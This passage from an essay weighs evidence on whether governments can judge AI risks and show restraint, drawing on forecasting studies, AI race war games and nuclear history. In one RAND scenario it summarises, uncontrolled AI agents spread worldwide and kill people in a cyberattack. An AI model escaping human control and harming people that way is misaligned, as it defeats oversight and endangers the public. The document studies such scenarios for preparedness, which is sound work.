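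How well a government judges the dangers of AI therefore depends largely on how it reaches its judgment. A permanent team of specialists who check one another's drafts might assess a danger well. A president and a few advisers who must respond within hours are in a position more like that of Friedman's officials, and Friedman notes that leaders often rely on intuition even when they have time for analysis.

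### The forecasting tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a tournament to find better forecasting methods. Research teams recruited volunteers to forecast world events, and IARPA scored the results. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock, 2015) reports on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 of the project's volunteers made about 199 events over two years.

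Individual skill was surprisingly consistent, which suggests the best forecasters were not just lucky. They tended to score well on tests of reasoning, know more about politics and be more open-minded. Training in probability helped, and so did working in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* reported that teams outperformed individuals by about 10 percent.

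The table, based on figures from Friedman, compares his officials with the project's volunteers and with paid workers from the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. It shows how often statements turned out to be true when people gave them an 80 or 95 percent chance.

| Stated chance | Officials | Good Judgment Project | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

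The project's volunteers answered different questions from the officials, so they may have done better partly because their questions were easier. The Mechanical Turk workers are a fairer comparison because they took the same survey as one class at the National War College, and they were about as overconfident as the officials.

US intelligence agencies made only limited use of these methods. The Pennsylvania group kept supplying them with forecasts after its victory. From 2010 to 2020 the agencies also ran an internal prediction market, in which staff traded on the outcome of events and the price served as the forecast. Stastny and Lehner found the market more accurate than analysts' reports, though Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell. The agencies then closed it. Laura Resnick Samotin, Friedman and Michael Horowitz, who studied the episode, blamed bureaucratic obstacles. Britain,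 by contrast, opened an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020.

Scoring forecasts would take little time. Friedman needed about 20 minutes per class to run his survey and give each person individual feedback. But he reports that US agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their accuracy, for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism, and every class he surveyed said such feedback was new to them. An agency that never scores its forecasts has no good way to know whether its warnings about AI are reliable.

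### From months to years

Almost all of this evidence concerns the near future. The Canadian forecasts covered periods of up to about a year, and the tournament questions mostly covered months. Mandel and Barnes found that forecasts of more than six months were as good as shorter ones, but that is little evidence about forecasts of five or ten years. The Canadian analysts also forecast the behavior of governments and armed groups whose past behavior they knew, and their unit produced more than 200 checkable forecasts a year, whereas analysts of transformative AI have no such record to learn from.

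Experts show some foresight even over longer periods. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. However, the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

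Forecasters have underestimated progress in AI itself, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues note in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In a 2022 tournament, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

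The best short-range forecasts may not be as accurate when the subject is AI, but officials are probably overconfident about it too, since Friedman found overconfidence in every group and on nearly every subject. An overconfident official could dismiss AI as hype or feel sure that a rival is about to win. A government would do better to track AI closely and forecast a few months ahead, perhaps with help from AI forecasting systems, than to base its plans on one date for the arrival of transformative AI.

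### Games about an AI race

In war games and tabletop exercises, players take on roles and respond to an invented crisis. These exercises come closer to testing what officials do when they could take a dangerous action, which forecasting records don't measure at all. The longest-running exercise on AI is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies and decide what to build and what to regulate as the technology advances. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years.

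Teams repeatedly fell into races. They often negotiated international agreements, but some teams later broke them. According to the facilitators, no team delayed deploying a system to make it safer. Games went better when rivals cooperated. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change a game's course.

There are several reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong support for the race models. Most of the players were students or people from companies and nonprofits, and none of the groups listed were from government. The findings come from the facilitators' experience, so they show roughly what was common but don't measure how often teams raced or cooperated. With so little at stake, players who came to explore the future of AI may also have wanted to see the most advanced systems before the session ended.

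The outcome of a war game depends as much on the rules as on the players. As in the formal race models, the designer has to decide how far a team falls behind if it takes precautions. If that penalty is large, a race is likely whoever plays. Unlike the simplest models, the games let players talk, make deals and break them. The broken deals suggest that a promise to slow down needs some means of checking that the other side has slowed down too.

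### Officials in a simulated AI crisis

The research organization RAND has included current and former officials in its games. Its "Day After AGI" exercises last two hours and usually imitate a meeting of senior US national security officials. Ten to 16 players act as cabinet members and agency heads, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the group recommends a course of action to the president. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and unfolds over two turns. Girven, writing for RAND in 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

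*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario that bears directly on racing. In the first turn, players learn that China has begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within a year. In the second, a US company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's, while those who worried most about the dangers of AI to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their restraint therefore depended on a forecast about a new technology, the kind of forecast for which there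 is the least evidence that officials have skill.

In another scenario, the players' choices depended on who had attacked them. A second *Infinite Potential* report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and other machines across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, players learn that the attack came from AI agents that no one controls and that are spreading around the world.

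Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and call for a forceful response, including moves to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them toward more aggressive measures. But if the attackers were rogue AI agents, the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks, and it could hardly get that help while acting against China. A government that wrongly blamed China could lose the partner it most needed. Friedman found that officials lean toward believing the hypothesis in front of them, which makes that mistake more plausible.

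The players found some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have entered. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines or analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly. Their restraint in a real crisis would depend partly on capacity, because an official who can identify the attacker and contain the damage has less reason to retaliate rashly.

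These games are limited evidence of how officials think. In the four runs of the cyberattack scenario, 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND also designed the exercises to find gaps in preparation, and Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The reports give more detail about what divided the players than about how many took each side.

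Two later sets of exercises had more participants or more senior ones. A third *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants, who responded to a simulated pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. They gave top priority to better biological surveillance. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* covers three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet.

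In the European scenario, criminals carry out cyberattacks with a government-backed AI model that the government partly controls. Then someone publishes the weights of a competing model with the same abilities and few safeguards, and the government loses its leverage. A main question for the officials was when a rising number of attacks becomes a national crisis. A government that cannot answer this question may respond too late to a danger that grows gradually.

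Elected politicians have also played war games. On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game about a conflict with China for members of two US House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that a bipartisan group played the US government, while an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played the Chinese government. The lawmakers' decisions included whether moving US forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Defense One (2026) reported that the organizers asked journalists to leave so the players could speak more freely. Privacy probably makes such a game more realistic, but also keeps outsiders from learning what the players chose.

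Governments have also begun to help organize exercises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on a full-day exercise that CIGI held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. It calls on governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately, though it describes its findings as preliminary.

Larger games can test causes more rigorously. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a game about cyber operations and nuclear weapons with 580 players, and varied what different groups knew about their own and their opponent's weaknesses. Fear that an enemy could hack their nuclear systems did not lead players to strike first with nuclear weapons. Players who were too confident in their own ability to hack the enemy posed a greater danger, because they planned more aggressive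 attacks on its nuclear forces. This is consistent with Friedman's surveys, which imply that overconfidence can weaken restraint as well as foresight.

AI models could make much larger samples possible. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which several models played out nuclear crises, points out that models can play thousands of games. But researchers would first have to establish how closely the models' choices match people's, and until then the results are evidence about the models and not about officials.

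Researchers could also do more to test for the most dangerous failure of restraint, an attack or other intervention to stop a rival's AI program. The think tank CNAS (2026) has urged US policymakers to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene against China's development of AGI. To be informative about restraint, the exercise would need to run many times with serving officials, and some groups would need to face a rival much further from AGI than their intelligence suggested.

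## Surveys of many historical cases at once

Governments have faced many real dangers, with far more at stake than players in a war game have. Several researchers have collected such cases to see how well governments prepared, or whether they held back from something tempting. Most of this work was done quickly, and it is better for generating ideas than for measuring how governments perform.

### Muehlhauser's question

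In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, asked *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* The post gives an optimistic argument, outlined by the researcher Carl Shulman, that AI will probably give visible signs that it is coming, that leaders who see them will take safety measures, and that these will be enough. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He thought that AI had a better than 10 percent chance of arriving without visible signs, that leaders often fail to act despite ample warning, and that the safety measures would probably fall short. In *Elites and AI*, a collection of opinions on the question, Muehlhauser answered "probably not". AI's progress since then has been highly visible, so the argument now depends on whether leaders respond to the signs and do enough.

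MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to examine how policymakers had handled comparable events. Sinick started out as an optimist, partly because so few nuclear weapons had ever been used. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* gives the first findings. It lists six features of AGI that a past case should share if it is to be informative:

1. The threat may become serious at an unpredictable time.
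2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may depend on solving a difficult problem of global coordination.
4. Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

| Case | Likeness to AGI | Verdict on policymakers |
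|---|---|---|
| 2008 financial crisis | Fairly close | They did badly, a small reason for concern about AI |
| Cuban missile crisis | Needs more study | They made many poor decisions |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Needs more study | They may have acted surprisingly fast |
| Smallpox eradication | Partial, since the disease was ancient and some countries had already eliminated it | They did well, but this tells little about AI |
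| Climate change | Weak, since the expected harm is smaller and falls mostly on poor countries | None |
| Solar storms that damage power grids | Weak, since the expected losses are too small | None |
| Cyberwarfare | Needs more study, since experts disagree about the danger | None |

MIRI warned that it could not draw confident conclusions from so few cases and called several of the investigations very shallow. Sinick relied on one book for the financial crisis and on the first 100 pages of another for ozone. The findings lean toward pessimism, and they are slightly stronger evidence for it because Sinick had expected the opposite.

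The fifth feature is doubtful. Leaders have a strong personal reason to avoid a catastrophe, but in a race they also have a reason to win, and in the models of Armstrong and colleagues the desire to win can outweigh the desire to avoid catastrophe. Weak personal incentives were one of MIRI's main reasons for setting climate change aside, so if leaders' incentives on AI are mixed, the slow response to climate change is more relevant than MIRI allowed.

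### Acting decades ahead

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) asked the narrower question of whether anyone has ever taken specific action against a severe, novel danger decades in advance, without the backing of most scientists and without feedback on whether the effort was working. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria.

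The total was a weighted average. The number of years in advance had a weight of 20, nearly half of the combined weight of 44. Lack of feedback had a weight of 10, the complexity of the prediction 5 and novelty 3. Severity, lack of scientific concern and how specific the solution was to the problem each had a weight of 2.

The leads averaged 5.6, and Korzekwa found no clear example of a prescient action, though six cases seemed worth a closer look. None scored above Leó Szilárd, the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb, whom Korzekwa rated 7.24 for comparison. Szilárd's foresight may have changed little. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes a study in which Katja Grace concluded that his campaign for secrecy probably slowed Germany's nuclear project, which fell far behind for other reasons anyway.

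The highest new score, 7.11, went to Alexander Fleming's warning about antibiotic resistance. Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, said in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it could breed resistant microbes. Korzekwa thought the warning came more than 20 years before the first documented resistant bacteria. On the survey's scale, 20 years' notice scores 9.6 out of 10 for timing, 10 years scores 7.1, and no notice scores 2.75.

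Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, examined the case at more length and found that researchers had seen resistant infections in 1942, three years before the lecture. If the threat began then, Fleming gave no advance notice, and the timing mark drops to 2.75 and the total to about 4, slightly below the survey's score for Hurricane Katrina. But Stewart would date the serious problem to the late 1960s, when the discovery of new antibiotics slowed and more than 80 percent of infections with one common bacterium were resistant. That date restores the 20 years of advance notice. Almost half of the score therefore depends on choosing an arrival date for a danger that grew gradually and has no obvious one.

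The case met the other criteria only in part. The problem was new, because doctors were not used to a drug that endangered the public when a patient took too little of it. The prediction had several parts: bacteria would evolve, penicillin would become plentiful, someone would invent an oral form, and patients would misuse it. A physician writing in 1944 had got the prediction wrong, reasoning that resistance was less of a danger with a drug given by injection. But Fleming was not alone in his concern, as the experts the British government consulted in 1947 agreed unanimously that unrestricted sale would be dangerous. Scientists could also watch resistance develop in the laboratory, whereas researchers worried about superhuman AI largely lacked such feedback when Stewart wrote.

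Britain restricted sales of penicillin in 1947, and by 1953 the United States required prescriptions for antibiotics. In the meantime researchers had discovered by accident that antibiotics made livestock grow faster. The United States licensed them for animal feed in 1951 and Britain followed in 1953, although members of Parliament knew about resistance. One asked whether they had "all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". In 1969 a government-commissioned report called for a partial ban. Stewart leaves open whether the lawmakers misjudged the risk, weighed it reasonably or gave in to short-term gain. Either way, Britain had listened to its scientists and then loosened its own rule within six years, once a profitable use appeared.

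The survey's totals deserve little trust. AI Impacts gave a low and a high estimate for each case, and the high one was on average 80 percent larger. Within those ranges, more than half of the cases could have outscored Szilárd. A high total also does not mean the prediction was right. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book that wrongly forecast mass famine, scored 5.99, ahead of the effort to fix the year 2000 computer bug at 5.76.

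A more reliable result is that almost everyone who prepared for a danger got more feedback than Korzekwa had expected. The people preparing for Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes, and Swiss planners fortifying the Alps could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests this could mean either that feedback is common, so people working on AI will get some too, or that AI is unusual in offering so little. Both interpretations are partly right. Developers can test each model and learn from its failures, but that may not reveal when a danger becomes irreversible. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues that governments could lose the option of restraining AI, points out that nobody knows how widely AI hardware can spread before control becomes impossible. Governments may find out only after they have passed that point.

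### Technologies delayed or abandoned

A government that cannot predict a dangerous technology decades ahead might still stop it when it is close to being developed. Many people doubt this. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that for technologies as widely useful as AI, "proliferation is the default".

In an essay for Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas presents counterexamples from a longer list, which he put at about 160 candidate cases. Many of those cases need much more analysis. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States put about half a billion copper needles into orbit to protect its radio communications, then abandoned the scheme. A Soviet committee blocked an early version of the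 internet.

One objection is that states dropped many of these technologies because they were expensive or did not work well, which takes no restraint. For instance, the list includes a ten-year AI program to build "machines that think", which the Pentagon's research agency ended in the early 1990s to put the money into more practical computing. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to buyers who thought gasoline cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation.

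Even when a government clearly did stop, it is hard to establish why. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather-control programs of the Vietnam War era. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, about Zahar Koretsky's research, credits a public outcry over cloud seeding in Vietnam. Inflation-adjusted US spending on cloud seeding fell from about $100 million a year in 1974 to barely $1 million by 2000. People still seed clouds on a small scale to prevent drought.

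Maas accepts that cost, redundancy and political infighting explain many of the cases, and finds sincere concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few. But Maas warns against assuming that whatever a state gave up must have been useless, since that assumption rules out restraint by definition.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* tries to answer the objection with a stricter test. It counts only cases in which someone stood to gain substantially from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group has investigated.

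| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to offset global warming | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
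| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards get the blame for harm but little credit for speed |

These sums are large enough to tempt anyone who could have collected them, but it is unclear whether anyone could. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason for doubt. Having a vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but it may not have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more. AI companies, by contrast, plainly expect to profit from what they build.

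The three cases also suggest that societies can refuse a valuable technology but may well refuse the wrong one. If the estimates are even roughly right, at least some of these refusals did more harm than good and would count as overreaction. The refusals did not always come from governments. Climate scientists kept geoengineering research taboo until the editor of a major journal broke with them in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

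Maas names several conditions that helped past restraint: slow development with no profits before a working product, control by a single institution, and public dislike of the technology. These conditions are weaker or missing for AI. Even *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls for building the means to halt dangerous AI development, acknowledges that most comparable technologies offered only modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will be extremely useful well before its development must stop. Partly successful restraint may also not be enough. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, but that a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone.

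### Reasoning from past cases

These lists can't show how often governments hold back, because they include only the times somebody did. A proper estimate would start with every dangerous and tempting technology that states considered in some period and trace what happened to each. Nuclear weapons come closest to allowing this. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 national programs they considered or began. The way researchers find cases adds to the problem. AI Impacts searched the internet, asked friends and offered a bounty for leads, all of which favor famous stories.

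Missing cases distort the record in two directions. Historians tend to study technologies that succeeded, a habit that *Technologies in Decline* calls "innovation bias", so governments may have shown more restraint than the record suggests. But the worst failures would also be missing, because nobody would be left to record them. If 100 worlds each faced a crisis with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone, about 70 would survive, and historians in all of them could truthfully write that no crisis had ever destroyed their world. They could write the same if the crisis had carried no risk. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak support for Sinick's early optimism. Near misses and smaller disasters are a better guide because they leave records.

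Hindsight makes it hard to judge the decisions that researchers do find. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people learned a great deal by building them. That may be so, but the outcome alone cannot show whether the signatories misjudged the risk, just as one outcome cannot show whether a single forecast was sound.

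A survey's answer can also depend on which technologies it compares to AI. Suleyman groups AI with printing and electricity, which eventually spread everywhere. *Efficacy of AI activism*, which looks at protest movements against six technologies, replies that lone inventors developed much of that group, while a handful of rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. It therefore looks for cases with similar forces behind them and similar reasons for stopping, such as nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops, and finds several in which protest probably helped. However, each case received only two to five hours of research, and the survey left out technologies that had drawn no significant protest. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. The Ottoman Empire's lack of a printing press until 1727 counts as a failure if the goal is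 to stop a technology forever, but as a success if the goal is to delay it by a few decades.

Past cases can be useful even when they don't closely match AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that many of them don't depend on the two technologies being alike, in response to the common objection that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and largely in private hands. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, some show that radical proposals were seriously considered in the past, and some draw the useful lesson that a policy which worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Ord (2022) suggests reading the history of the atomic bomb like a traveler's account of a nearby land, which can warn of dangers but can't replace a map.

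## The nuclear weapons record

From 1945 onward, American and Soviet leaders made decisions about nuclear weapons with poor information, a hostile rival and the risk of catastrophe if they misjudged. Historians can now read many of the secret papers and compare what officials knew with what they chose. The American government had good forecasts of the arms race from the beginning but rarely acted on them, and most of the restraint came after the race was well under way.

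### A race that scientists predicted

On June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory warned the government about a nuclear arms race. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an international agreement the race would start no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. The scientists thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

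The Franck Report argued that foreign physicists already knew the basic science and that a country as large as the Soviet Union was bound to have uranium. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many nations, because a surprise attack on Japan might destroy the trust that an agreement would need. For readers who thought agreement hopeless, it argued that the United States should delay the start of the race and use the time to extend its lead. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), the report did not persuade Secretary of War Henry Stimson or his advisers, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

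*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the US government's two leading science administrators told Secretary of War Henry Stimson in 1944 that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked the high-grade uranium and the precision industry to do so. Many officials shared his view, and the Soviet test in 1949 surprised most of American intelligence.

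### The Baruch Plan

For a few months in 1946, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main scientific consultant, concluded that inspections alone could not prevent an arms race. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear plant with a military use. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the plan's final stage.

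President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch told the UN's atomic commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the plan's terms harsher, so that no state could veto action against a violator and punishment might include atomic attack. The Soviet Union would also have to submit to a survey of its uranium before the United States gave up anything important. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviets held only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their ore, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

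The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament before controls. All states would destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the talks.

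Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had several problems, each enough to make it fail. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials wanted to keep their country's bombs to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement, though they caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

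They draw some encouraging lessons for AI. A proposal that would normally sound naive can become official policy if the technology is frightening enough and politics is already in upheaval, and even hard-headed nationalists may support it. But that support can be cynical. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda, so a government's offer to control AI jointly would be weak evidence that it was willing to restrain itself. The order of steps also matters, because whoever discloses or disarms first takes the greater risk. Failed talks can also leak secrets, offend allies and raise public hopes that the government cannot meet.

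### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, American officials debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite nuclear fusion and might be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers. All eight who met opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave a concerted effort to build a hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years. It objected that the weapon would have no limit to its power, no known civilian use and hardly any targets except whole cities. The members thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb, and they recommended studying how to make more atomic bombs. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen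 bomb unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, suggested inviting other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, which had been one of the main obstacles to agreement in 1946, because a hydrogen bomb needs testing and other countries could probably detect a test.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it. They argued that an American bomb might also deter war, and that these considerations outweighed the moral objections. Other supporters, according to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, thought that forgoing the bomb would make the United States a second-class power at best.

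On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. He said he was responsible for seeing that the country could defend itself against any possible aggressor (Nuclear Museum). Within days, Britain announced that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, had confessed to spying for the Soviets. Truman ordered an all-out program six weeks after his first decision, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) concludes that the Fuchs case influenced him.

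Soviet records support part of each side's argument. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* shows that Soviet physicists were already studying a hydrogen bomb by June 1948, so American restraint in 1949 could not have kept them from starting. But Truman's announcement may have hurried them. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* reports that a Soviet committee took up the project within four days of the announcement, and that by the end of February the government had ordered a bomb and set deadlines.

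The United States exploded an 80-ton experimental device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviets tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry, but its design could not reach the largest yields. They tested a fully modern one in November 1955. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) argue in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the 1953 bomb was a serious weapon and probably a crucial step toward the later one. A huge American test in March 1954 also helped. Goncharov writes that it convinced Soviet designers that a better method existed, and they found it by the end of April. The committee's majority had warned that the world would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon could work.

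Nobody tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi suggested. Stalin would probably have refused it or cheated, but the risk of asking was small. By November 1952 the United States had tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, more powerful than the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. The country could have waited for evidence of a Soviet test without leaving itself defenseless.

### The missile gap

The Soviet hydrogen bomb program was real, but a few years later American officials prepared for a Soviet missile force much larger than the real one. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. By September 1961 the agencies had used photographs from the first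 spy satellites to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number seems to have been about four.

President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap and resisted the largest demands for new spending. But much of his evidence came from secret flights by U-2 spy planes, so he could not use it in public. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, found within weeks of taking office that the gap was probably imaginary. The administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles and expanded the missile submarine fleet. The Air Force had wanted far more Minutemen, so Kennedy and McNamara showed some restraint. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

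The false estimate contributed to the build-up by making moderation look reckless, though the military and Congress also had other reasons to want missiles. Better intelligence corrected the error within about four years, but by then the government had made commitments that were politically hard to reverse.

### Cuba

In October 1961 the Kennedy administration announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. This exposed Khrushchev's bluff and gave him a reason to catch up quickly. In 1962 he secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which he also wanted to protect from an American invasion. American intelligence judged in September that he was unlikely to put missiles there, but a U-2 photographed the sites on October 14.

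When Kennedy first met his advisers two days later, he and most of them leaned toward bombing the sites. They kept the discovery secret for nearly a week while Kennedy settled on a naval blockade. The Joint Chiefs continued to favor air strikes and an invasion. None of them knew that the Soviet force in Cuba had about 40,000 troops, roughly four times the American estimate, and already had dozens of nuclear warheads for battlefield use. An invasion could easily have led to nuclear war.

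Both leaders then held back. On October 27 a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's approval and killed its pilot. Kennedy decided not to retaliate. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its own missiles from Turkey, and Kennedy publicly offered not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

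The leaders had much less control over their forces. Also on October 27, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. Other accounts of the incident are less dramatic. The same day, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters tried to intercept it.

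The Cuban missile crisis ended peacefully largely because of restraint and time to think, though luck probably helped too. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even. In the investigation MIRI published, Sinick argued that even a 1 percent chance of all-out nuclear war would count against the leaders, because they had strong personal reasons to avoid it. His point applies mainly to the decisions that created the crisis. Once it began, Kennedy and Khrushchev both did better than many of their advisers would have.

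### False alarms

Governments also had to avoid starting a war by mistake. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

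In this case the safeguards worked because the officers had several independent sources of information. The outcome of a Soviet false alarm in September 1983 depended more on one man's judgment. A new satellite system reported five American missiles, and ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a war with so few missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The system had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. Petrov may not have prevented a war single-handedly, because his superiors might also have doubted the warning. But an officer who trusted the equipment would have reported an attack to leaders who already feared one.

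### Restraint that held, and its cost

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using one, and the Soviet Union did the same in Afghanistan. The Cuban missile crisis made agreements easier to reach. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Testing continued underground, so the ban did more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race.

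The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has never taken effect because several states, including the United States, have not ratified it. Even so, at the start of 2026 North Korea was the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998. That February, an American diplomat accused China of secret tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

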